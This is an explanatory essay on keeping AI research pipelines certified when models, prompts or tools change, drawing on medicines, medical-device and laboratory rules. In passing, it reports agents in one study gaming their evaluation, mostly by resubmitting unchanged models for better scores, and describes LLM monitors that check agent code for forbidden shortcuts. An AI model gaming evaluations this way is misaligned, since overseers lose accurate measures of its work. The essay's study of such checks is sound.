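# Keeping an AI research pipeline certified when its model, prompts or tools change

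## What a certified research pipeline is and what can change in it

An AI research pipeline is a system in which language models (programs trained to produce text and code) plan, run and write up research with little human work on each result. Such pipelines exist in machine learning, where most experiments need only a computer, and in fields like astrophysics that work on recorded data. They can produce results faster than people can check them. One way to handle this is to test the pipeline instead of every result, then issue a certificate recording the judgement that a stated version of the pipeline meets stated criteria for a stated kind of research.

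A certificate describes only the tested version. Operators rewrite instructions, companies replace models and software libraries change, so the running pipeline eventually differs from the one that passed. What then happens to the certificate depends on change control, the rules for recording, assessing, testing and approving changes to a certified system.

### The parts

A research pipeline is built around one or more models. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that takes a broad topic in machine learning and returns a finished paper. Its more open-ended version uses different models for different jobs: OpenAI's o3 proposes ideas and criticises code, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 writes the code, GPT-4o inspects the plots and o4-mini reviews the paper. Each model also runs with settings, such as how much randomness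 goes into its choice of words. When Yamada and colleagues put models of different ages into the same system, the newer ones produced papers that the system's own automated reviewer scored higher.

Prompts are the standing instructions that the models receive. One of The AI Scientist's prompts describes the model as an "ambitious AI PhD student", and another lists ten example datasets, which people can extend. Adding a dataset in this system therefore means editing a prompt, even though it sounds like a change of materials.

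Scaffolding is the program around the model that feeds it context, calls tools, retries steps and decides when to stop. The AI Scientist's scaffolding divides the experimental work into four stages, from a first working prototype to ablations (experiments that remove one piece of a method to see what it contributed). Within each stage it grows a tree of attempts, extends the promising branches, occasionally repairs a broken one, and stops any experiment after an hour. Scaffolding can also be thin. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave their agents (models that act in a loop, using tools and reading the results) some helper functions and no set workflow, because in early trials prescribed workflows often made the agents perform worse. A thin scaffold leaves the operator less to record, but more of the pipeline's behaviour then comes from the model.

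Tools are whatever the models can call on, such as a code interpreter, web search or a graphics processor for training runs. The AI Scientist also queries two services its operators don't control: Semantic Scholar, an index of scientific papers, and Hugging Face, a public store of datasets.

Graders score the work, and their errors pass straight into the pipeline's output. The AI Scientist's reviewer combines five separate reviews into one verdict. Yamada and colleagues compared its verdicts with real conference decisions and found a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers) of 69%, against 66% for human reviewers in a 2021 experiment. But it accepted 45% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for the human reviewers.

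Finally, the pipeline includes human steps. Yamada and colleagues picked the most promising outputs at each stage before sending three AI-written papers to a conference workshop, where one scored above the acceptance threshold. The share of good papers from such a pipeline depends partly on this selection, so a certificate earned with human selection would not cover the same software without it.

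### One pipeline at work

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) describe a pipeline they built to study how language models behave. It starts from a fault in a small model, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong, and looks for a training method that reduces the fault without damaging the model's general ability.

Four "librarian" agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 first search the web and write a shared survey of earlier methods. Five researcher agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then work in parallel. Each gets a briefing, based on a fixed template, that defines the fault, explains the scoring, lists the benchmarks (standard tests) and the model's current scores on them, and states the hard rules. Each researcher reads the survey and a leaderboard, ranks a few ideas and writes up its favourite as a short paper without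 results. The scaffolding freezes the paper before any score exists, so that nobody can change the reasoning afterwards.

Two language models then read the agent's code as monitors. One looks for forbidden shortcuts such as training on benchmark data, and the other checks that the code does what the paper describes. If both approve, the agent trains the small model for about half an hour, a separate evaluator scores it, and the score is added to the leaderboard. The next round starts in a fresh session, with a memory file of what the agent has tried. The rounds continue for up to 48 hours. Before admitting any benchmark, people read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses.

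For all ten faults that Chen and colleagues studied, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untreated model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The researchers also removed parts of the scaffolding one at a time, with the model unchanged. Without the forum where agents read one another's results, the pipeline closed 17.1% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 23.3% with it. Without the literature survey, it closed 20.7%, compared with 29.4%. Cutting off internet access made no detectable difference. Each condition was a single run, so the figures are only suggestive.

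This pipeline already has limited change control. The monitors' approval applies only to the exact code they read, so any edit requires a new approval, and the evaluator does not score unapproved code. The rule covers the training methods that the agents write, but not the briefing template, the monitors or Claude Opus 4.8.

### Certifying the process

One reason to certify the process is the volume of its output. Chen and colleagues' agents proposed 1,601 methods, far more than a person could inspect by rerunning them. Human checking may also fail on the research where it matters most. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that errors can get past flawed human judgement on tasks that are hard to supervise.

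Most existing proposals still focus on individual results. *Rethinking Publication* (Lu, Karanjai and colleagues, 2026) proposes that journals certify each paper separately for whether its findings hold and for whether the best pipeline at the time could have produced it without human direction. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), from Google, presents an automated integrity audit of AI-generated papers. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Pennock, 2026) makes the human scientist responsible for overseeing the agents, but leaves the duty to monitor, audit and evaluate their performance to future research.

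To issue a process certificate, a certifier would run the pipeline on known-answer tasks, which are research tasks whose correct result is already established, and count how many it gets right. The certifier would then infer that the pipeline is about as reliable on questions whose answers nobody knows. That inference depends on the process staying the same and the new questions resembling the test questions, so the certificate has to contain more than a score.

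A pipeline's certificate has to identify the version it covers, part by part. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026) strictly defines when an old test record still counts. An authorised signer must have signed the record, it must not have expired, and the result must have been a pass. The test rules, the context of use and every declared input must also be identical to those on record, with the inputs compared by digital fingerprint.

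A pipeline's declared list of parts can be incomplete. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed 38,083 changes to 714 public data-processing pipelines. In 3.3% of the changes, the pipeline's own rules would have reused an old result even though the code or configuration behind it had changed. This happened at least once in 31% of the pipelines. Automatically adding each step's imported code to the declared list cut the rate to 0.4%. These were ordinary machine-learning pipelines without AI researchers. An AI research pipeline is probably harder to list completely, because some of its parts run on other companies' servers, where the operator typically sees a model's name but has no fingerprint to show whether the model has changed.

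The certificate also has to name the kind of research. Wen and colleagues had their agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. On a dataset of chat preferences, the agents' best method recovered 97% of the performance lost to the poor labels, while two of the researchers had recovered 23% after a week of tuning. When two methods were tried on other subjects, one worked on mathematics but failed on code. A top method tried at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4, gained half a point, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that their own adaptation of the method caused the production-scale result, and all these results concern particular methods, not how often the pipeline errs. But their explanation, that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models on which they were found, is a good reason not to extend a certificate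 from one kind of research to another.

A certificate also covers the criteria and the test evidence, and their details matter. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the small model's general ability. Scores on a 200-question test of following instructions fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, yet every method passed. With so few questions, the check could not distinguish a drop from chance unless it exceeded roughly 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse but does not show that ability is unchanged. A certificate therefore needs to include the number of tasks, the rule for passing and the scores, which become the baseline for later versions.

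A search in early December 2026 found no body that certifies AI research pipelines. The closest was BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, which combines adversarial testing with a structured audit and covers the privacy, security, safety and reliability of AI agents in businesses. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, an assessment under the same standard, AIUC-1, begins by defining which agent systems it covers and typically takes four to eight weeks. The group's announcement of a trustmark for certified agents also mentions quarterly adversarial tests. None of this covers whether an agent's research findings are true. For AI systems in general, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) describes safety claims as resting on tests by the developers or by assessors they chose, and calls for accredited auditors.

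The certified research pipeline is hypothetical, though its parts exist. The rules that people might apply to it come from medicines, medical devices, testing laboratories and software.

### An invented example

In a made-up example, a pipeline designs, runs and writes up experiments on model behaviour. A typical question is how often a model abandons correct answers when the user disagrees. The operator rents the main model from an outside company and supplies the prompts, the scaffolding and a grader. The certifier gives the pipeline 200 tasks of this sort whose answers are already established. The pipeline reaches the established conclusion on 160 of them, or 80%, and the certifier accepts that score for research on model behaviour.

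Even before anything changes, a score of 80% means that one conclusion in five was wrong on the test, and nobody can tell which of the new results will be wrong. The score may also be too high if a task rests on a published finding, because the model may have seen the finding in training or may find it by web search instead of working it out. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes one way around this. The system's lead agent can ask for a test on synthetic data that contains a known signal, so the right answer is known but unpublished. In the invented example, the certifier could do something similar by training small models to have a particular fault and asking the pipeline to find it.

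### Who makes the changes

How a change can be handled depends largely on who made it and whether the operator knows about it. The operator's own edits, such as a reworded prompt, a higher limit on retries or a new grader, are the easiest to handle because the operator can log each one and hold it back until someone has assessed it. The operator can also build the pipeline so that its edits to itself are handled this way. The astrophysics system adds to its own analysis tools, but only through a checked process that records each new tool as a single change, so that a person can withdraw it in one step. Changes to memory are easier to overlook. Chen and colleagues' agents add entries to the shared survey while they work, so what a later session reads depends on what earlier ones wrote. A certificate should state whether the pipeline starts each project with an empty memory.

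Some changes come from outside the pipeline with notice, as when a provider announces a new model release. The operator can often postpone such a change by version pinning, which means requesting a fixed, dated model version instead of whatever the provider currently serves, but only while the provider keeps the old version available. A new model also usually comes with other changes to the pipeline. Wen and colleagues ran their agents on Claude Opus 4.6. The later pipeline of Chen and colleagues, who include two researchers from the earlier team, runs on Opus 4.8 and adds librarians, monitors and a fixed cycle of steps. Giving each agent a different research direction had sped up the earlier agents a great deal, but it made no difference in the later pipeline. The research problem had changed too, so this result can't be attributed to the model, but it shows why a design choice tested with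 one model may need testing again with the next.

In a silent update, the provider changes what it serves under the same name without telling users. The operator's records look the same before and after, so if the 80% pipeline drops to 70% the following week, the operator has no event to connect the drop with and may not notice it.

Changes in the outside world often aren't made by any one person. The AI Scientist drops any idea that looks too similar to published work in Semantic Scholar, so an idea that passes in March could fail in June only because the index has grown. Software libraries can also change this way. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla counted changes to the software environment separately, because such a change could plausibly affect every step of a pipeline and no one could tell from the files alone whether it did.

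An unchanged pipeline can produce different outputs from identical inputs, which is called nondeterminism. Agents can exploit this variation. Of the 39 methods that Chen and colleagues flagged for cheating, 26 involved an agent resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a better score. Because of nondeterminism, a lower score after a change does not prove that the change did harm. The operator has to decide, with evidence, whether the changed pipeline still meets the criteria of its certificate, a process called revalidation. The evidence is usually a retest, which is a fresh run of all or some of the certification tests.

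People who accept all of this can still disagree about how to handle the certificate. On the strictest view, any change suspends it until the pipeline passes a retest. Under another approach, the certifier approves a predetermined change control plan along with the original pipeline. The plan lists the changes the operator may make later and the test each must pass. Some would rather test the running pipeline continuously on known-answer tasks and act when its scores fall, whatever the cause. Others would check the results instead of relying on a process certificate.

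## Suspending the certificate at every change until a retest is passed

On the strictest view, a change to any part of the pipeline suspends its certificate until the new version passes a retest.

Suppose the operator of the invented pipeline that got 160 of 200 known-answer tasks right rewords the prompt that tells the model how to pick a statistical test. The score of 160 applies only to the old version. The new one might get 160, 130 or 175, and nobody has measured which. The operator may still run it, but its results are uncertified until it passes a retest, so people have to check them one by one, as they would for an untested system.

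### The case for suspension

A certificate already relies on the uncertain assumption that a pipeline that does well on test tasks with known answers will also do well on questions without them. Applying the certificate to a changed pipeline adds a guess that the change did no harm, and a retest replaces that guess with a measurement. Drapeau (2026) makes the same point about medicines manufacturing in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*. He calls a system's validated state "a claim about continuity", meaning that the old test evidence is meaningful only while the system in use is close enough to the one tested.

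Without a retest, somebody has to judge whether the change is harmless, and that person usually works for the operator, who wants the pipeline running. Automatic rules can also wrongly classify a change as harmless, as Mukhopadhyay and Nalla found with data-processing pipelines.

A wrong judgement is also hard to notice afterwards, because a wrong finding looks much like a right one. Other researchers may build on it before anyone repeats the experiment. Under suspension, every certified finding comes from a version that passed, so if a flaw later turns up in that version, the operator knows which findings to withdraw.

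Research can continue during a suspension as long as the old, certified version still runs. The operator keeps using it while testing the new version, and switches once the new version passes. If the new version fails, the operator discards the change and loses only the resources spent on the test. The strict view therefore depends on the operator's ability to freeze a pipeline, and much of the argument about it is over whether any operator can.

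### The European draft for medicines

Medicines regulators have drafted a rule for AI that comes close to this view. *Annex 22*, which went out for consultation in July 2025, would add a section on AI to the European guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules for how companies make medicines. PIC/S, a cooperation scheme among medicines inspectorates, worked on the draft with the inspectors' working group of the European Medicines Agency (EMA).

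The draft applies to AI models in critical uses, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, such as accepting or rejecting products. It covers only models that are static (their parameters stay fixed during use) and deterministic (identical inputs give identical outputs). Large language models fall outside that scope, and under the draft companies should not use them in critical applications. In less critical work, qualified people must make sure the outputs are suitable.

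Section 10 requires a company to place a tested model, the system around it and the whole process under change control before putting the model into operation. The company must document any later change to these, including a change to the physical objects the model inspects, and evaluate whether the model needs a retest. It must fully justify any decision not to retest. It also needs effective ways to detect unauthorised changes, and it must regularly monitor the model's performance and whether the incoming data still resemble what the model was tested for.

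This is a little weaker than suspension, because a company may skip a retest if whoever wants to skip it can justify doing so. Scilife, which sells quality-management software, gives an example of a change that such a rule should catch. A camera system has inspected vials reliably for a year when a routine supplier update replaces its detection model. The screen looks the same to the operators, but the company has not validated the new model.

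The draft also allows a company to test the model less where a person makes the final decision. The company must then monitor that person's training and consistency, as it would for any other manual process, and may have to check every output. A research operator could similarly rely on human review while a certificate is suspended.

The restriction to deterministic models makes the retest easy to interpret. If a fixed model gives a different answer for the same image after a software update, the update caused the difference. With a nondeterministic language model, a retest has to separate the effect of the change from ordinary variation between runs.

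Drapeau argues against insisting on determinism. Drug companies already validate processes that vary, such as potency tests that use living cells, and they rely on staff who vary even more. They measure the variation, set limits for it and monitor it. In his account, language models are difficult because they combine variable outputs with training data that users can't inspect and changes that vendors control.

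He would test the whole workflow, including the people. His model is the test manufacturers run on sterile filling lines, where staff go through every normal step with a growth medium in place of the drug. A clean room does not make up for poor technique, because the room and the staff pass or fail together. Approval would cover one person using one version of a system for one task, and a change to any of these would mean reassessing it. This extends the strict view to people whom software records miss, such as those who pick The AI Scientist's best papers.

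The exclusion of language models may be dropped. According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* page, the 2025 consultation suggested support for allowing generative AI in medicines manufacturing, and the agency organised a two-day workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to get expert advice on safeguards. The questions included how safeguards could stay effective when the underlying model is updated or retrained, and how a manufacturer could keep track of changes when its AI comes from a cloud supplier. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' group, said in Cell & Gene's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026) that the drafters had to decide whether to classify models by their impact on products and patients instead of by whether they are deterministic.

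Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* still described Annex 22 as a consultation draft on 4 November 2026, with about 1,300 comments received. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets the last quarter of 2026 as the target for sending a final version to the European Commission. That date may well slip. The plan gave the same target for a revision of Annex 15, on validation, and the Commission is now due to publish that revision in April 2028, according to the corrected timetable in *Corrigendum*, a notice on a GMP news site.

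### Testing laboratories

Laboratories that test water, food or blood work under a more flexible rule. ISO/IEC 17025 (2017), the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires a laboratory to determine the influence of any change to a validated method. The laboratory has to validate the method again only if the change affects the original validation. The standard is stricter about the software that manages a laboratory's data. The laboratory has to authorise, document and validate every change to that software, including configuration changes, before putting the change into use.

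Suppose a laboratory measures pesticide in fruit and wants to run its extraction at a higher temperature. A chemist knows roughly how heat affects the compound. She can also add a known amount of pesticide to a clean sample and see how much the method recovers. From the theory and this small check, she can often tell whether the old validation still holds.

Nobody has a theory of that kind for a reworded prompt or a new model. The only way to determine the influence of such a change is to run the pipeline on tasks and check the results, which is a retest. The laboratory rule is therefore almost as strict as suspension for prompts and models. It is more lenient for parts whose output the operator can compare exactly. If a new version of a statistics library returns the same numbers on a stored set of inputs, the operator has some evidence that the change had no influence, without running any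 research tasks.

When the body that issues a standard method revises it, the standard also requires the laboratory to check again, as far as necessary, that it can perform the method. This works because the laboratory can read the revision and see what changed. Model providers rarely publish enough detail for an operator to see what changed in a model.

### How to freeze a pipeline

The parts the operator writes are the simplest to freeze. Prompts, settings, scaffolding and grading instructions are text, so the operator can keep them in a repository that records every edit and gives each version a fingerprint.

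The operator lists the exact version of every software library and tool, then builds a container, which packages a program with the libraries it needs. The container has its own fingerprint, and the operator can start the same one a year later. It doesn't hold anything the pipeline fetches over the internet, so for an outside source such as Semantic Scholar, the operator has to store a dated copy or save the responses and replay them.

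An operator who rents a model can pin it by requesting a specific version, if the provider allows it. OpenAI, for example, has offered one of its models both as gpt-5-mini, a name that can come to point at a newer version, and as gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07, which refers to a single version, or snapshot. Not every provider offers this choice. In early September 2026, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* page listed the dated version behind each of its model names, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 behind deepseek-v4-flash. An operator could write that version into a certificate, but users requested the model by its undated name, which DeepSeek told them to use to get the latest version.

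The most complete method is to keep a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that its training produced. The operator can then fingerprint the file and load it again whatever the provider does.

The scaffolding can then compare every fingerprint with the list in the certificate at the start of each run and block the run if any differs. This check would enforce suspension without relying on anyone to remember the rule.

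### When the provider withdraws the model

Pinning lasts only as long as the provider keeps serving the pinned version. At OpenAI, a deprecated model works only until an announced shutdown date. The company blog Private DevOps reports that on 11 June 2026 OpenAI gave notice that it will remove six dated snapshots on 11 December. They include o3-2025-04-16 and gpt-5-2025-08-07, which will be removed 16 months after the date in its name. The AI Scientist used o3, so a certificate for that version of the system would soon cover something that nobody could run through OpenAI's own service.

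Six months is enough time for a retest, but other models get less notice. A third-party guide, *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, gives the minimum as three months for some specialised variants and as little as two weeks for preview models. The recommended successor can also change during the notice period. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page at first recommended gpt-image-2 as the replacement for the image model gpt-image-1-mini, but before the shutdown date OpenAI was recommending two versions of gpt-image-2.6 instead. An operator who had spent the summer retesting with gpt-image-2 would have had to decide whether to start again.

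Some users stop pinning when a model is retired. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked whether moving from the dated gpt-5-mini snapshot to the undated name was safe and recommended, and which model the undated name would then point to. For a certified pipeline, that move would replace one known change with any number of later ones.

When OpenAI shuts down a snapshot, requests for it return an error, so the pipeline stops and produces no uncertified results. On 10 September 2026, however, DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash and retired V4 Flash, along with an experimental vision variant released only 20 days earlier. According to its *Change Log* (2026), it temporarily routed requests for both old names to the new model "for compatibility". A pipeline that requested deepseek-v4-flash kept working, but its answers came from a model with a different architecture.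 The log has no earlier entry announcing the retirement.

DeepSeek announced the change, but an operator who didn't read the announcement that day would have kept issuing results under a certificate for a model the pipeline no longer used. The rerouting was convenient for most customers, and the new model scored higher on DeepSeek's benchmarks, but an error message would have been better for a certified pipeline.

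The same day, DeepSeek (2026) said that from 14 September it would also send all requests for its larger model, V4 Pro, to V4.1-Flash. That gave users four days, far less than an assessment under the AIUC-1 agent standard takes. DeepSeek then withdrew the plan "in response to user demand" and kept V4 Pro available. Customers can evidently influence these decisions, but an operator could hardly have counted on that happening.

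DeepSeek also changes models while keeping their names. Between 24 April and 10 September 2026, deepseek-v4-flash stood for three different models: a preview, a July version and V4.1-Flash. The July version had the same architecture and size as the preview, and DeepSeek had redone only the last stage of training, but it reported agent scores far above those of the preview of its larger model. On 17 October it replaced the model behind the newer name, deepseek-flash, and the score without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, rose from 36.8 to 42.6. DeepSeek also advised users to upgrade DeepSeek's scaffolding program to get the best from this version, so the model change would have led to a second change inside the pipeline.

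A strict operator would have to suspend the certificate after each of these changes, including the improvements, because a better benchmark score doesn't measure performance on the certified research tasks. With the old model gone, the operator also can't keep the certified version running during the retest or run it alongside the new one, and has only the stored baseline scores for comparison.

### What open weights fix

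Some companies, including DeepSeek, publish their models' weights. Willison noted in August, in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* (2026), that the weights of the July version of V4 Flash were available. An operator who had certified a pipeline on that version could have downloaded them and kept using the model after 10 September, because a provider cannot retire a copy stored on the operator's own disk.

However, moving to that file is itself a change, because the same weights can run under different serving programs, on different hardware and at different numerical precision. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026) page links to instructions for running DeepSeek's V4 models, and the linked setup uses a four-bit number format. Rounding numbers more coarsely can change what a model writes. To avoid a retest at the worst moment, the operator would have to run the model from stored weights before the first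 certification and record the serving program, hardware and precision in the certificate. Even then, identical requests may give different outputs unless the operator also makes the computation deterministic.

The hardware is expensive too. V4.1-Flash, the smallest model in its family, has 552 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone fill 552 gigabytes, far more than a single graphics processor holds. An operator can rent the model from a company that hosts open weights, but that company controls the precision and the software and may change them.

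Open weights also don't help when a pipeline uses a closed model. The AI Scientist and the pipeline of Chen and colleagues both rely on closed models, so their operators would have to accept the provider's schedule for model changes or choose a different model, perhaps a weaker one.

The provider may also run other parts of the pipeline. In November 2026 DeepSeek began offering web search, file reading and link reading as optional features, with its own service making the tool calls and assembling the model's context. An operator who uses these features and stores the model's weights would preserve the model but not this part of the scaffolding.

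### Where a strict rule runs into trouble

A frozen pipeline can still go wrong when its use changes. In Pharmaceutical Online, the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a drug company's tool for rating the seriousness of manufacturing problems. The tool was trained on data from a site that made sterile products. At a packaging site, it looked for words such as "sterile", found none, and rated every problem medium or low, although some should have been high. Each rating looked plausible to the people approving it, and they saw the pattern only when they put months of ratings together. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it wasn't trained on. A research certificate has the same weakness if the operator moves a frozen pipeline to new kinds of question and nobody counts that as a change.

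Requiring a full retest after every edit also encourages operators to save up many edits and test them together. If the score then drops, they can't tell which edit was responsible. When a library has a security flaw, the operator must choose between running software with a known hole and suspending the certificate to fix it. An operator under a deadline may also be tempted not to record a small edit, and then the certificate is wrong without anyone outside knowing.

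The biggest practical difficulty is deciding what counts as a change. The certificate would almost never be in force if it were suspended for each new entry in Semantic Scholar's index, or in the survey that Chen and colleagues' agents share. The operator could freeze the index and clear the survey before each project, but a pipeline that checks whether its ideas are new needs a current index. A certifier could instead run the test tasks with several dated copies of the index and certify the pipeline for any index of that kind. That is a sensible solution, but it means the certifier approves some changes before they happen.

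## Approving kinds of change in advance

A predetermined change control plan extends this kind of advance approval from a paper index to prompts, tools and models. If a change listed in the plan passes its test, it goes into use under the existing certificate, without a new application. The certificate therefore covers a range of versions, most of which don't exist yet.

### FDA's rules for medical devices

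The most developed rules for such plans come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. A maker usually has to apply again to make a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for makers who want to retrain their software whenever new data come in.

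FDA proposed predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) in 2019, and the first ones appeared as early as 2020, according to a briefing by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress wrote them into law in December 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts a plan for an AI device should contain, and the August 2025 reissue keeps them. The plans are optional. FDA staff explained in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), that a plan applies only to the version of the device it came with.

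The description of modifications lists each change the maker plans to make and the reason for it. FDA recommends limiting the list to a few specific changes that the maker can test, such as retraining the model on more data of the same kind or supporting new hardware. The maker also states how often it expects to make each change and whether software or people will apply it.

In the modification protocol, the maker sets out how it will make, test and release each change. The maker fixes a test and pass mark for every change in advance, and compares the new version with both the original device and the latest modified one. Developers must not have access to the test data. If a maker plans to reuse test data, FDA asks how it will keep developers from learning too much about them. A research operator that retests its pipeline on the same 200 tasks faces the same risk, because each failed retest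 reveals something about which tasks the pipeline gets wrong. The certifier could reduce this risk by keeping the tasks secret and returning only the scores.

The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes. The maker compares the device with each change made separately to the unchanged device, considers how one change affects another, and describes the combined effect of all the changes.

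One of FDA's hypothetical examples is a hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its maker plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. To pass, the new version must give significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it catches) must not be worse than the original's by more than a set margin. The statistical test for the sensitivity condition is called a non-inferiority test.

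FDA's examples also show what falls outside a plan. The retrained monitor can predict instability before it starts, which the old one couldn't do. The maker needs a new application to advertise this, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. The plan for a skin-lesion program allows it to run on other phones whose cameras meet a minimum specification, but not to use heat-sensing cameras or give advice directly to patients instead of their doctors. The maker of ventilator software makes a change that is on its list, but needs a new application because it has to measure the result against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. A change to the plan itself usually needs a new application too.

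When a version fails its test, the maker records the failure and does not release the change. It may test again only if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan. The same rule would be important for research pipelines, because their scores vary from run to run. If a reworded prompt makes a pipeline so much worse that it has a one-in-five chance of passing its retest, an operator who may try five times has a 67% chance of passing at least once. Chen and colleagues' agents did this when they resubmitted unchanged models to try to get a better score. Under a rule like FDA's, an operator could retest after a server crash but not because a run was unlucky.

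### How makers have used the plans

Few makers of AI-enabled medical devices have adopted predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). Dabek and colleagues at Washington University School of Medicine in St. Louis found that only 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI-enabled devices FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one, as Eglovitch reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). The researchers call this a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers remain unidentified. One reason may be that FDA published its final guidance on these plans only in December 2024.

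The study also examined what the plans disclose. A list of modifications was available for 90% of the plans, and all four elements it checked for (the list, the protocol, the impact assessment and a way to notify users) were available for 72%. For about one plan in ten, users could not find out which changes the maker may make. A research certificate should come with its full plan, because readers of a certified finding need to know which versions of the pipeline the certificate allows. The study did not examine whether devices got better or worse under their plans.

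The maker of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, has carried out a planned change, which *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy cases it correctly clears) as the original. The maker also had to show that it was not inferior to the previous version in subgroups of patients. Using both conditions is sensible because with a fixed target alone, a good version could get much worse and still pass, and a comparison with the previous version alone would let each update be a little worse than the last.

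A more relevant example for a research pipeline is UpDoc, which helps adults with type 2 diabetes follow their clinicians' insulin plans. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, its maker describes it as the first cleared medical software with patient-facing language models. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc includes a change control plan that lets the maker adjust the default blood-sugar range, add newly approved insulins, translate the app or take readings from a new kind of monitor. Every automated software test must pass, readings from a new source must match hand-entered values exactly, and the dosing logic must stay deterministic.

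The list does not include replacing the language model. The maker can require a 100% pass mark because it tests parts that have one correct output. That pass mark would be useless for a research pipeline that gets 80% of its tasks right when working normally.

### The European Union's rule

The EU AI Act has a similar but much less detailed approach. Providers of high-risk AI systems must show through a conformity assessment that their systems meet the Act's requirements, and must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Broadly, this is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Changes that the provider defined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation do not require a new assessment.

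*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how precisely a provider must define the changes it plans in advance. A provider might write that it will adopt better models as they become available, then claim that it had planned every replacement. FDA's guidance makes this harder because it requires a test and a pass mark for each listed change. European medical device law also has no direct equivalent of the AI Act's "substantial modification", so a maker of medical AI may have to judge the same update under two rules. A research certifier borrowing from both systems should require the level of detail that FDA does.

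### Sorting changes by risk

A plan also has to settle how much testing each kind of change gets. Under FDA's rules, a maker needs only to document a minor change, but must run the plan's tests for a change the plan lists and apply again for any other significant change. The agency is considering a similar range for devices built on generative AI. It requested comments in an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which does not set policy. The options range from documenting a change in the maker's own quality system to getting FDA authorisation beforehand, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

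For a research pipeline, the tiers could be record only, focused retest and full revalidation. If a change is record only, the operator logs it and keeps running the pipeline. In a focused retest, the operator runs the certification tasks the change is most likely to affect. In a full revalidation, the operator runs every task and checks every criterion in the certificate.

Small edits can have large effects, so the tier should depend less on the size of an edit than on whether the operator can confirm that the part's output is identical. An update to a statistics library, for example, can go in the record-only tier if the operator confirms that its output hasn't changed. Any change to the text a model reads should get at least a focused retest, however short the edit. The certifier should assign the tiers in the plan, before a particular change comes up, because an operator with a deadline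 has a reason to choose the lowest one.

A single overall score on a retest can hide a serious loss. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that companies building software on rented language models score each category of test prompt separately. The company writes "production contracts", which are measurable rules for the model's output, and sorts its test prompts by the kind of harm a failure would cause. A compatibility gate holds the update for review if any category's score falls short of the contract. For a coding assistant, the paper's example thresholds are a pass rate above 95% on database code, perfect compliance on output format and no security violations.

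They tried this on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, using 25 prompts for short programming jobs. Most changes in behaviour occurred on prompts that required a strict output format. For example, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt called for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its answers in extra data. Code for logging users in and querying databases stayed stable, so an operator who tested only those jobs would have missed most of the changes.

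In their small study, Chishti and colleagues ran each prompt three to five times by hand, through a web interface that does not show exact model versions. They describe individual failures but give no failure rates, and they admit that they set their thresholds by intuition and wrote their prompts around failures they expected. One database function passed every test with Sonnet 4 and failed a test the next day. They took this as a sign of a silent update, but ordinary variation could also explain it, since identical prompts passed in one run and failed in another. The case for separate categories is still strong because it follows from how averages work, but the study does not show where a certifier should set the pass marks.

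### A sample plan

The sample plan below uses invented numbers for the invented pipeline that got 160 of 200 known-answer tasks right. Suppose 160 was the average of three runs and the tasks come in four groups of 50. In the first group, the pipeline measures how often a model does something (44 right). In the second, it compares two models (42 right). The third group has comparisons where the correct answer is "no difference" (38 right). In the fourth, the pipeline looks for a fault that the certifier deliberately trained into a small model (36 right). The old and new versions each do the relevant tasks three times, and the certifier compares the averages.

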